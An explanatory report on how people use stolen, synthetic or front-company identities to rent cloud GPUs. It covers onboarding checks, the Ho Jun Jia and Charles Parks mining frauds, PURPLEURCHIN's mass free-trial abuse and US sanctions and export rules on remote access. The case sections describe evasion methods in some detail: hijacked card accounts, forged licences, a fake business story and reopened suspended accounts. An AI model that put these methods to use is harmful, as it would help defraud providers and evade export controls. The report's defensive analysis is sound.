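# Fraudulent identities and front companies used to open cloud GPU accounts

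## How cloud GPU accounts are opened and who lies to get one

Cloud GPU account fraud means renting computing power under a false or borrowed identity. A GPU (graphics processing unit) does many calculations in parallel, which makes it useful for training and running AI models and for mining some cryptocurrencies. The best GPUs are expensive, so companies with data centres rent them out over the internet. Most applicants give their real identity, but some use another person's name or card, invent a person, or sign up through a front company instead of in their own name.

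Cloud GPUs are usually rented as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider supplies processors, storage and networks, and the customer runs its own software on them. The customer picks a type of machine and a region, the provider starts the machine, and the customer logs in from anywhere and is charged by use. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider can cut off access at any moment, which a seller of chips cannot do. The provider cannot take back computing that the customer has already used. Much therefore depends on onboarding, the steps between an application and the first use of the service, and on how thorough the provider is about "know your customer" (KYC), the banks' term for collecting and checking facts about who a customer is.

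### One application, step by step

Anyone with a browser and a bank card can apply for an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS's beginner tutorial, *Module 1*, puts the whole process at ten minutes. The applicant enters an email address and an account name, and AWS emails back a code. Entering the correct code shows that the applicant can read that mailbox but reveals little about who they are. Even an honest company's address may not name a person, because AWS advises businesses to use an alias that will still work after the person who set up the account leaves.

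The applicant next enters contact details and chooses a personal or business account. The two work identically and differ only in the billing information AWS asks for. At this point, the name, the address and the existence of the business are based only on what the applicant entered.

The applicant then provides a payment card. AWS places a small hold on it and requires the billing address to match the one the bank has on file. This shows that the card works and that the applicant knows the cardholder's address, but AWS assumes that the applicant is the cardholder. Google Cloud does much the same for its free trial, with a hold of at most one dollar and, in some countries, a check on the applicant's bank account. It lists verifying identity among its uses for the payment details. In effect, the cloud provider relies on the identity check that the bank did, perhaps years earlier, on whoever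 opened the card account.

In the last step, AWS verifies the applicant's phone number by sending a code by text or voice call, and it may add a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. An AWS help page lists this step under "Identity verification", though a correct code shows only that the applicant can answer that phone. The page mentions further verification only for accounts in India. Activation usually takes minutes and at most a day. None of the published steps involves an AWS employee looking at a passport or a company register.

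Providers hold more information than the sign-up form contains. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers, found that providers typically collect IP addresses, device types, languages, time zones and government identity documents. It judged that customers could falsify much of the information about themselves. But a customer would find it very hard or impossible to alter the billing records of which hardware it used and for how many hours.

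A new account usually cannot start a GPU right away. Each account has a quota, the most capacity it may use at one time, and providers set the first one low. For the company's separate European cloud, AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default quota of five virtual processors for ordinary machines and zero for the G and P families, which have the GPUs. During its free trial, Google Cloud bars customers from using GPUs, requesting more quota, or mining cryptocurrency. After a customer upgrades to a paid account, Google Cloud still caps GPUs across all regions, and the customer must request quota for each GPU model in each region as well as a higher overall cap.

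These limits also affect honest customers. In a forum post, *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a paying Google customer describes wanting a single GPU for a small Korean speech model, at an estimated $35 to $140 a month. The customer's overall cap was zero, and the system automatically refused the request to raise it. One complaint doesn't show how often strict defaults block legitimate users.

A request for more quota is the first point at which a person at the provider may look at the account. AWS's *How do I increase the service quota of my Amazon EC2 resources?* says that the company reviews every quota request for EC2, its service for renting machines. The customer may now tell the provider what the machines are for, but the provider has to take that on trust. Egan and Heim note that statements of planned use are hard to verify, because providers offer privacy as a selling point and some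 design their services so that they cannot see a customer's data at all. AWS and Google also raise quotas without a request as an account's usage grows.

The final step is billing, which is generally deferred, so the customer uses the service first and pays later. Google Cloud's *Find out your Cloud Billing account type and charging cycle* explains one common version. A new self-service account gets a payment threshold, for example $100. Google charges the card when the month's costs reach the threshold, and any remainder is due on the first of the next month. If an account in good standing reaches the threshold and the charge goes through, the threshold rises, which can happen several times. The threshold roughly limits how much Google can lose to a new customer who never pays, but an account that runs up costs very quickly can exceed it before Google's systems register the spending.

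### Large contracts, neoclouds and resellers

Businesses can ask for more generous terms. Google Cloud will consider monthly invoicing for a company that has been on a business register for at least a year and expects to spend at least $40,000 a year. Invoiced customers can also raise their quota limits. Google issues each invoice by about the fifth business day of the following month, and its documentation gives 30 days as an example payment period. On those terms, a company that has shown it has existed for a year can get about two months of credit, because a GPU used on the first of March need not be paid for until early May.

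A customer that wants thousands of GPUs wired together for months will usually negotiate a contract. According to Egan and Heim, the parties normally fix the total amount of computing at signing. The order also specifies the kind of GPUs and how the provider should connect them. There are few such customers, and each is worth a lot of money, so the provider can justify checking them more closely. Those checks could include the ones Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require for the very largest users: proof of incorporation, lists of directors, and the names of the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. They expected most companies to have these papers ready, since their banks ask for them. In 2023, when they were writing, they found no obligation on US cloud providers to verify a customer's identity before providing advanced computing.

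A large cloud company such as AWS, Google or Microsoft sells hundreds of services, so a new customer can bring in revenue for a long time without using a GPU. A neocloud, a newer company whose main business is renting GPUs, has little else to sell, so it would lose more business by giving new customers a default GPU quota of zero. Both types of provider can bill customers in much the same way. The neocloud Nebius, for example, charges a bank card monthly or whenever spending reaches a threshold that depends partly on the customer's payment history, according to its *How a billing threshold works*.

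A reseller buys cloud capacity and sells it on under its own contract. The provider's customer is then the reseller, and the provider may never deal with the end user, whose work runs on the GPUs. The reseller can pass every check described so far because it is a real company with a working bank account, but those checks don't identify the end user. This is why Egan and Heim put "sublessors" on their list of things a provider should investigate.

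### Four kinds of false customer

Applicants who lie about themselves do it in four main ways, and a single case may combine several.

An applicant with a stolen identity uses a real person's details without consent. Prosecutors accused Ho Jun Jia, a citizen of Singapore, of posing as a California video game developer to get cloud services (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*).

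Stealing a card is narrower than stealing an identity, because the thief can use the card number but sign up under another name. The same indictment alleges that Ho used card details belonging to residents of California and Texas.

A synthetic identity describes a person who doesn't exist. The fraudster often builds it from a mix of real and false details, such as one person's genuine tax number with an invented name and a new email address. Stolen identities sometimes come to light when the victim reads a bank statement and complains, which doesn't happen with a synthetic identity.

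The fourth kind hides behind a company. A shell company is a registered company with little or no business of its own, and there are lawful reasons to have one. A front company has a visible business that hides the party it acts for. The nearest example in the prosecuted cases is Charles Parks. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York (2025), reported in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* that he registered accounts through his own companies and told one provider about an online training business that did not exist.

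### The thief of service and the evader

Those four labels describe the lie. They leave open what the liar wants, and the choice of defence depends mostly on that.

A thief of service hides to avoid paying. According to prosecutors, Ho and Parks both did this to mine cryptocurrency, which is much more profitable when someone else pays for the computing power. An evader pays in full but hides who is using the GPUs. The hidden user might be on the Entity List, the US list of parties to whom nobody may export controlled goods and technology without a licence, or on the SDN list, the US Treasury's list of parties with whom Americans may do almost no business, including providing services. It might also be a company whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is in a country under US export restrictions.

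If a provider replaces deferred billing with bank transfers in advance, a thief has nothing to steal, but an evader can still pay. The small hold on the card and the address check don't stop an evader either, because the card is genuine and belongs to it. Thresholds and quotas that rise with good behaviour may even help an evader, because they reward prompt payment. After a few months of settled bills, it has the same record as the provider's best customers and a larger allowance than it started with.

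Checking every applicant against the Entity List and the SDN list, and tracing the owners of every company, is a sensible defence against people evading sanctions or export controls. It does not stop a thief who signs up under the stolen identity of a Texas resident, because the resident is on neither list and has no foreign parent company. Comparing the applicant's face with an identity document should stop some of these thieves, but an evader can have a real director of an existing company pass that check with a genuine passport.

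Providers discover a thief fairly soon, when a charge fails or a cardholder complains, but an evader's account produces no such event. Heim and colleagues note that providers typically cannot inspect a customer's code or data, so a barred company training a model can look to the provider much like a permitted company doing the same.

Thieves cost a provider money, so it has good reason to pursue them even when no law requires it. Because evaders bring in revenue, a provider will probably look closely at a large customer that pays on time only if a regulator forces it to or it fears a regulator. A provider can accurately report very low fraud losses and still know almost nothing about its exposure to evaders.

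### Break-ins and open renting

Breaking into an honest customer's account is a separate problem because it involves no false identity at sign-up. The name, card and phone number on file are all correct, so better checks on applicants would not prevent it. Defences include multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password. AWS recommends it for an account's main login. News reports can confuse these break-ins with sign-up fraud. Prosecutors in the Parks case define "cryptojacking" as the unauthorised use of another party's resources to mine cryptocurrency. That definition covers both intruders and customers who lied on the form, so a count of cryptojacking cases may include both.

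The second is renting openly under one's own name where the law allows it, which involves no deception. For several years, US export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but left Chinese companies largely free to rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that US Representative Michael Lawler complained to Congress that the controls let China "access our tech through the cloud".

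Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), summed over all the chips involved. TPP is roughly a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000, so the limit corresponds to about 750 such chips.

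The new licence requirement does not apply below that limit, though other restrictions, such as the SDN list, still do. The legal status of older arrangements is less clear, because BIS also made claims about the legality of some past deployments that the law firm Morrison Foerster considers contestable. The rule gives a Chinese company that wants several thousand GPUs a much stronger reason to conceal its name than it had a month earlier.

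## What two prosecuted mining frauds and bulk trial abuse show

The best-documented frauds at cloud sign-up are thefts of service, because an unpaid bill gives the provider a reason to call the police. Ho Jun Jia and Charles Parks both pleaded guilty after using millions of dollars' worth of computing power to mine cryptocurrency, running up very large bills on a small number of accounts. By contrast, a group that security researchers call PURPLEURCHIN took a few dollars' worth of computing power through each of more than 100,000 accounts.

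### Ho Jun Jia

In 2016 Ho opened an AWS account in his own name to mine cryptocurrency, according to The New Paper's court report, *Singaporean impersonated US game developer chairman to buy $7m of cloud services*. AWS barred him after a few months because he could not pay. The following year he forged US driving licences for members of a fraud forum on the dark web. In return, the forum's owner gave him the names, addresses and card details of about 70 people, including Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video game company Riot Games.

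In October 2017 Ho took over Merrill's online American Express account and diverted its emails to his own address. On 3 November he registered with AWS as Merrill. AWS's card check did little to stop him because he now controlled the cardholder's account.

Over the next three months Ho bought about $5.2 million of computing from AWS in 40 purchases. AWS suspended the account for verification more than once. Each time, Ho got the genuine documents he needed from Merrill's American Express account. He also forged a driving licence using a photograph of Merrill he had found online. Brewster (2019), who reported for Forbes on a search warrant in the case, adds that Ho gave AWS one of Merrill's real home addresses.

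A 2019 US indictment alleges that Ho also exploited the reputation of the games company, which, according to the security news site Threatpost, was already a large AWS customer. Ho allegedly registered a web domain imitating that of a firm the company had recently bought, and wrote to AWS as an invented contact called Daniel Piers. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington alleges that he persuaded providers to grant him higher account privileges, more processing power and storage, and deferred billing. He was briefly one of AWS's largest customers by data usage. AWS would probably have questioned orders of that size from an unemployed man in Singapore, but they are much less surprising from the head of a big games company.

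According to The New Paper, Ho used about $1.87 million of computing in December. AWS's attempts to charge Merrill's card failed, but Ho persuaded AWS to continue service. He used another $3.21 million in January before AWS suspended the account on the 27th.

Those two months account for nearly all of the $5.2 million, leaving roughly $120,000 for November. Brewster reports that Merrill's card paid AWS $135,000 in December, which roughly matches that amount. The same card paid for Riot's real AWS services, and US prosecutors say the developer's finance staff paid some of Ho's bills before anyone noticed the fraud. If the December payment did cover November, AWS had just seen "Merrill" pay a six-figure bill with a card it already knew, which would help explain why it was patient about the next bill.

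AWS had its clearest chance to refuse Ho when the card charges failed. Stopping the account then would have avoided most or all of January's usage, which made up over 60% of the total and ran at about $119,000 of computing a day.

AWS could also have easily checked Ho's story much earlier. Riot was an existing customer, so an AWS employee could have used the contact details on file to ask Riot whether Merrill had opened another account. A forged licence would not have affected the answer. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024), AWS instead chased payment by email. Ho had created a Gmail account in Merrill's name, so the reminders presumably went to him.

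Ho pleaded guilty in Singapore in March 2022 to 12 charges, and that June a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. The charges included unauthorised access to computer material and drug consumption as well as cheating, so the sentence doesn't reflect only how seriously the court took cloud fraud. The Star (2022) reports that he also got about $250,000 of services from Google as Merrill, and $21 from AWS under a second man's name. Merrill received refunds and lost nothing. Ho had repaid nobody by the time he was sentenced.

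The guilty plea establishes that Ho impersonated Merrill and deceived both providers. The claims about the imitation domain, Daniel Piers and Ho's use of an Indian technology founder's identity are allegations that rest on the US indictment alone. According to The Register's *US charges Singapore coin miner with conning cloud firms* (2019), the indictment's 14 counts were eight of wire fraud, four of access device fraud and two of aggravated identity theft. US prosecutors date the whole scheme from October 2017 to February 2018 and put the unpaid services at more than $5 million, which fits the Singapore figures.

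### Charles Parks

Parks, who lived in Omaha, Nebraska, ran his scheme from January to August 2021. He used a variety of names, but some of his email addresses belonged to companies he operated, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC, the second of which shared his online nickname. Ho had needed a famous man's reputation to get large amounts of credit, while Parks got it as the owner of two obscure companies. This suggests that a genuine company registration proves little about a customer.

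Parks invented a training business and told one provider that it would serve 10,000 students at the same time, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. The lie explained why a new customer might suddenly need a lot of capacity. The providers raised his service levels and let him defer payment. SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million* reports that the higher service levels included access to GPUs.

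The providers asked Parks about his data usage and growing unpaid balances, but he deflected their questions. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Alleged Cryptojacking Scheme Consumed $3.5 Million of Stolen Computing*, prosecutors never explained exactly how he obtained the extra capacity and deferred billing. Other providers could have learned more from that explanation than from any other part of the case.

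Parks used more than $3.5 million of computing. Data Center Dynamics' *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* reports that, according to the indictment, $2.5 million of this came from a company in Seattle and more than $969,000 from one in Redmond, Washington. Prosecutors named neither company, but the descriptions fit Amazon and Microsoft.

Reddick reports in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* that Parks allegedly opened five accounts at one of the two companies. Twice he began using a new account within a day of the company suspending the previous one for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". This was the provider's best chance to refuse him, because it had already decided that its customer was a fraud, but it supplied him again under another name.

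A better check of his passport might not have helped much, because the provider needed to connect the new account to the old one. Without that link, it could have required any account to pay a substantial bill before getting a large quota or deferred billing. But Ho's case suggests that this second defence has limits, if Merrill's card did pay for Ho's first month.

Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. Prosecutors had also charged him with money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions, but his plea did not cover those charges. The US Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case* lists the many names and email addresses, the deferred billing and the deflected questions among the facts presented at the plea hearing. The details about the five accounts and the one-day gaps come from press reports of the indictment.

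In August 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced Parks to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz. The court left restitution for later. Parks took about two-thirds as much computing as Ho but received about a tenth of Ho's ten-year prison sentence, a large gap even allowing for Ho's other offences.

### PURPLEURCHIN and the free trial

In October 2022 the security company Sysdig published a report on a group that mined cryptocurrency using free accounts. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, calls the practice "freejacking" and compares it to coupon fraud. The main targets were companies such as GitHub, which automatically builds and tests programmers' code, and Heroku, which runs customers' applications. The free GitHub accounts came with ordinary processors, not GPUs, but GPU providers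 can still learn from the case because they too face one person applying many times.

Each free GitHub account included 2,000 minutes of computing a month, or about 33 hours, on a small machine with two processor cores. Morin estimates that an abused account cost GitHub about $15 a month, and that abused accounts at the other services cost those providers $7 to $10. Spending half an hour of an employee's time to investigate a possible $15 loss would make no sense, so the group was safe as long as each provider looked at its accounts one at a time.

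Estimates of the group's size vary a lot. Morin counted more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at a similar service called Buddy. In January 2023 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a total of more than 130,000 accounts in *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, including 100,723 at Heroku. Unit 42 had collected over 250 gigabytes of the group's own software and traced its activity back to August 2019, which probably explains most of the difference.

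Both companies sell cloud security products, so they have some incentive to exaggerate the threat. But the Heroku figure is a count of unique accounts in the group's own data, which makes it more reliable than an extrapolation.

The group was still opening GitHub accounts in November 2022, a month after Sysdig's report publicized it, at a rate of three to five a minute. Even the lower rate, if sustained, would come to more than 4,300 accounts a day. The group also ran up bills on some accounts by exceeding their free allowance. One of the largest unpaid balances that Unit 42 found was $190, though it suspects that others were much larger. Unit 42 infers from the unpaid bills that the group used fake or stolen cards.

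If each of the Heroku accounts used one month's free allowance, at $7 to $10 per account, the total would be between $700,000 and $1 million, about what Parks took from the company in Redmond. The true figure could be well above or below this, since some accounts may have lasted a few days and others many months.

A provider had little reason to refuse any single PURPLEURCHIN application, but it could act once it could tell that hundreds of accounts belonged to one customer. Most of the GitHub usernames that Morin lists combine the same few words, such as "web", "app" and "linux", in different orders and often padded with eights, a pattern that is easy to see in a list. The group later switched to randomly generated names, so a provider would then have had to notice that the accounts were running very similar mining jobs over and over.

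Google Cloud's ban on GPUs in free trials is a simpler defence, because someone who opens 100,000 trial accounts still gets no GPUs. But honest newcomers can't try a GPU before they start paying.

### The economics of mining on rented GPUs

Cryptocurrency miners use computers to compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the winner receives new coins. A miner's income is therefore roughly proportional to its share of the network's computing power. Commercial miners keep costs down by buying their own machines and looking for cheap electricity. A cloud customer also pays for the provider's buildings, staff and network, and for the freedom to stop at any time, none of which earns extra coins.

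Parks mined about $970,000 of cryptocurrency with $3.5 million of computing, or about 28 cents for each dollar of computing. A miner who paid that bill would have lost about $2.5 million and needed a discount of more than 72% to break even.

Ho's results were similar or worse. The New Paper valued his 1,468 ether (the Ethereum network's currency) at between 818,000 and 2.14 million Singapore dollars at the time, or about US$0.6 million to US$1.6 million at the exchange rate in the same report. The range is imprecise because prosecutors said the stolen computing produced only part of the ether, and Ho allegedly mined other coins too.

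| Case | Computing used, at list price | Value of coins mined | Coins per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, 2017–18 | about $5.4 million | $0.6–1.6 million (ether only) | 11–29 cents |
| Parks, 2021 | about $3.5 million | about $970,000 | 28 cents |
| PURPLEURCHIN, Morin's 2022 estimate | about $103,000 | $137 | 0.13 cents |

If L is the list price of the computing and y is the value of the coins it produces per dollar, a paying miner earns (y − 1) × L and loses money when y is below one. A thief earns y × L minus the cost of getting the accounts. That cost was small for Parks, who boasted in a YouTube video of spending ten days on "a really nice crypto script" and not working for the rest of the year.

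The typical culprit wants money and has no use for GPUs beyond making it. Ho was unemployed, and Parks was trying to build a following as a cryptocurrency influencer. A provider can treat heavy mining on full-price GPUs as a warning sign before any bill is due, because a customer who intends to pay has little reason to do it. A few cases will be innocent, such as a developer testing mining software.

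The figures for computing used are what the providers would have charged. Their real losses were probably smaller, because running a machine that would otherwise have been idle costs its owner mainly electricity and wear. But if a provider had to turn away a paying customer, its loss was about the list price. This is more likely when GPUs are scarce.

Nobody has been able to mine ether since 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that does not reward miners. Ether had made GPUs in particular worth stealing. Parks also mined litecoin and monero, but litecoin miners mostly use purpose-built chips, and monero's developers designed it for CPUs. GPU miners moved to smaller coins that paid out far less in total, so the return today is probably well below 28 cents on the dollar.

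That makes the fraud less attractive but still profitable. At two cents per dollar of computing, Parks's $3.5 million would still have produced $70,000. PURPLEURCHIN was active after the Ethereum change and earned far less than two cents per dollar. Morin doubted that the income fully explained the effort, and suggested that the group might be practising for more valuable coins or preparing to attack the ledgers of small ones. So the group's persistence is only weak evidence that thieves will keep mining at such low returns.

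A thief who would otherwise have rented a GPU to train an AI model saves a dollar for every dollar of computing stolen, more than three times what Parks got per dollar stolen from mining. On that reasoning, theft should shift from mining towards AI work.

The documented cases don't show this yet. None of the reports on Ho, Parks or PURPLEURCHIN describes AI work. *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023) describes mining too, even though the abused platform was built for AI. The miners got free access to Vertex AI through courses on the teaching site Coursera. Google could have blocked them when they first ran something the course didn't call for, since the contents of a course exercise are known in advance.

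One possible reason for the lack of AI cases is that all of these frauds began by 2023, and demand for AI computing has grown enormously since. Another is that mining is easier to notice. Providers have immediate grounds to suspect mining on their GPUs, but they expect customers to train AI models, so a thief who trained one might attract no attention until the first bill went unpaid.

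## What the law requires a provider to know about its customers

American banks must verify a new customer's identity, but as of December 2026 American cloud providers appear to have no equivalent duty, although the Commerce Department proposed one almost three years ago. AWS had commercial reasons to check whether Ho was really Marc Merrill, but no general identification law required it to.

The law forbids providers from serving certain parties. A provider can obey only if it knows something about its customers, and how much it needs to know depends on the prohibition.

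### Sanctions and the SDN list

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. An American provider may not rent any GPU to a listed party, whether it is in Virginia or Singapore. Near-total US sanctions on places such as Iran and North Korea also require a provider to consider where its customers are.

A provider can't comply just by comparing names with the list, because OFAC also treats a company as blocked if listed parties together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. If one listed person owns 30% of a company and another owns 25%, an American provider must refuse the company even if its own name isn't on any list. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a rule in 2025 to extend its own controls to affiliates of some listed companies, but then suspended it until 9 November 2026, with the option of an extension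 (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025).

OFAC can fine a provider that did not know it was serving a blocked party. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC about $3 million over 1,339 apparent violations. Many of these were sales through resellers in which Microsoft lacked complete information about the end customer. OFAC also found that Microsoft's screening had missed some blocked parties whose names were in Cyrillic or Chinese characters.

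Because liability is strict, a provider breaks the sanctions rules if a listed party opens an account by posing as a Texas resident, even if the provider checked the list and found no match. OFAC does count careful checks in the provider's favour when it sets the penalty.

### The Entity List and the sale of computing time

BIS's Entity List restricts exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Whether a company needs a licence to rent a GPU to a listed party therefore depends on whether selling computing time counts as an export.

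The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that its export regulations do not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. It took a similar view of software on American servers, provided that the foreign user could not download the software or receive its code.

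Chinese companies used the gap that the opinions created between the rules for buying chips and the rules for renting them. Even a company on the Entity List could rent thousands of advanced GPUs outside China, as long as it was not also on the SDN list. Companies such as Singapore's Megaspeed built businesses on meeting this demand, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). In August 2026, BIS was still reviewing how Chinese AI companies lawfully rented Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links that review to the attention that Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, had drawn to the practice.

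The gap may help explain why the prosecuted sign-up frauds involve thieves and not evaders. Until November 2026, a Chinese AI company that wanted foreign GPUs usually did not need a front company, because it could sign the contract itself. The lack of court cases from those years is therefore weak evidence of how many evaders will use false identities now.

### The customer identification rule proposed in 2024

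On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American IaaS providers verify their foreign customers. The order was aimed at foreign hackers, who were renting American servers briefly and moving on before investigators could trace them. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a second purpose, to learn when foreign customers trained very large AI models on American clouds.

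Commerce combined the two in a rule it proposed in January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. Providers would have had to find out whether each customer was foreign. They would then have collected the following from every foreign customer:

- name and address, and for a company its principal place of business and the country whose law it was formed under
- the means and source of payment
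- email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses the customer used to reach the account, with the date and time of each use
- the beneficial owners, meaning anyone with substantial control of the company or at least 25% of it, a threshold that US bank rules also use

Providers could verify these details with documents, other evidence such as databases, or both, and could match the effort to the risk. They needed written procedures for what to do when they could not establish who a customer was, including when to refuse or close the account. They had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

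A foreign reseller of American cloud services would have needed its own identification programme, and the American provider would have been responsible for making sure it had one. If the reseller failed to run the programme and did not correct the problem, the provider would have had to end the relationship. This requirement would have helped identify end users, because the reseller's customers would have had to identify themselves to the reseller.

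The proposal gave providers 15 days to report a transaction in which a foreign person could train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. Commerce was to define such models separately. Biden's order had provisionally defined them as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster that fast would need about 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia GPU that AI companies then used most.

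The cases of Ho and Parks show a weakness in the proposal. Parks was an American in Nebraska, so the full identification procedure would not have applied to him. Ho was a foreigner posing as an American, so the proposal would have helped against him only if AWS had discovered his nationality at the first step.

Cloud companies and their trade associations also objected that serious attackers would use stolen identities, so honest customers would bear most of the burden. The reply is that prevention was only part of the purpose. Payment details and a dated record of IP addresses can help investigators identify an attacker who gave a false name, or link several accounts to the same person. That seems a good reason to keep the records, but a weaker one to require a passport from every customer.

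Another objection was that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. The requirements would have burdened these customers, and a French company might reasonably dislike an American agency requiring details of its owners. Commerce tried to reduce the burden by offering exemptions to providers with strong programmes for deterring abuse. Egan and Heim's point about existing bank paperwork also applies to large corporate customers, but much less to a student who wants one GPU for an afternoon.

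Providers also objected that they could not report on AI training without looking at customers' private work. This objection was less persuasive for the very large models the order targeted. Heim and colleagues pointed out that billing records show which hardware a customer used and for how long. A provider can tell without reading any code that a customer has rented tens of thousands of connected GPUs for three months, although it may need to ask what they are for.

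President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports. He left his own 2021 order in place that day, so Commerce could still pursue the identification requirements. Commerce had not published a final rule by then, and the proposal appears never to have taken effect. Providers can still use the proposal as a guide to what a future American rule might contain.

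### Guidance and licence conditions from 2025 to June 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), meanwhile, approached remote access through its existing export controls. Its January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule* added a red flag to the agency's guidance for exporters. The red flag concerned IaaS providers that helped certain foreign-headquartered companies train models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) were subject to BIS controls. This got around the 2009 opinion, because renting out a GPU might not be an export but sending the finished weights abroad could be.

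BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but warned in guidance issued the same day that existing weapons controls could still apply to cloud training. Exporters might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew that the provider would use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans might also need a licence to support such training. Further guidance listed warning signs in chip sales, such as a data centre that could not confirm it had enough power and cooling to run the chips.

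The May guidance was a narrow restriction for an ordinary provider. It applied only if the provider knew that a customer was a Chinese AI company and also knew something about the military use of a model that might not exist yet.

In January 2026 BIS made customer checks a condition of some export licences (Federal Register, 2026). The rule covered certain advanced chips that BIS was now willing to consider licensing for China. Applicants had to show that the final recipient of the chips would use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent remote use by unauthorised parties. They also had to list any remote end users that were located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent had its headquarters there.

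An exporter therefore had to know its customer's customers before it shipped anything, but only if it was seeking such a licence. A customer list made before the chips arrive also becomes less informative as tenants come and go, unless somebody updates it.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that BIS's June 2026 guidance confirmed an existing licence requirement was still in force. It applied to advanced chips sent anywhere outside the United States for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country in group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, so exporters wondered whether BIS had suspended it too. A Chinese company could not avoid the licence by having the chips delivered to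 its subsidiary in Malaysia, but it could still rent chips there that belonged to somebody else.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The November rule closed much of that gap by applying the licence requirement to the chips that go into a data centre, without declaring that renting is an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It covers customer companies that meet the headquarters test in the June guidance. The bureau considers applications case by case.

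The restriction still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Japan starts with only Japanese customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, the owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original export. The rule also applies to foreign server manufacturers, even if the American chips are a small part of their product.

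The rule also covers indirect access. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* gives the example of a cloud reseller that trains models for a Chinese company. The company might never log in to a GPU, but the computing would still be for its benefit.

#### How many GPUs the limit allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a data centre exceeds the rule's limit of 12,000,000 with its 760th H100. H100s commonly come in servers of eight, so the limit is about 95 servers. According to TechPowerUp, this is equivalent to around 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

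This is less than a hundredth of the cluster speed in Biden's order, so it covers many more customers than the AI reports would have. TPP doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips, so a customer could use 700 H100s for a year without reaching the limit, although using 800 for a weekend would exceed it. Running at 40% of their peak speed all year, those 700 chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than half of what the research group Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4 in 2022.

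A provider also needs to know whether the limit applies to each covered customer or to all of them together. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". Morrison Foerster describes the limit in terms of access by covered companies at a data centre, which supports counting them together. TechPowerUp goes further, describing aggregate TPP as the sum for every accelerator in the facility.

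The most sensible working assumption is that the limit applies to the total capacity serving covered companies. If each customer had a separate allowance, a data centre could serve any number of Chinese companies with 700 H100s each, which would defeat much of the rule's purpose. Counting every GPU in the building would mean that one Chinese customer with a single GPU could put a large data centre over the limit. But counting every GPU is not absurd when customers share the same pool of machines, and a provider with many such customers should ask BIS before relying on a more generous reading.

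Small accounts matter because the limit applies to customers' combined TPP. If 200 Chinese customers each rent one server with eight H100s, their 1,600 GPUs have a total TPP of about 25 million, over twice the limit. The provider can't calculate that total unless it knows where each customer is headquartered, including customers far too small to need a negotiated contract.

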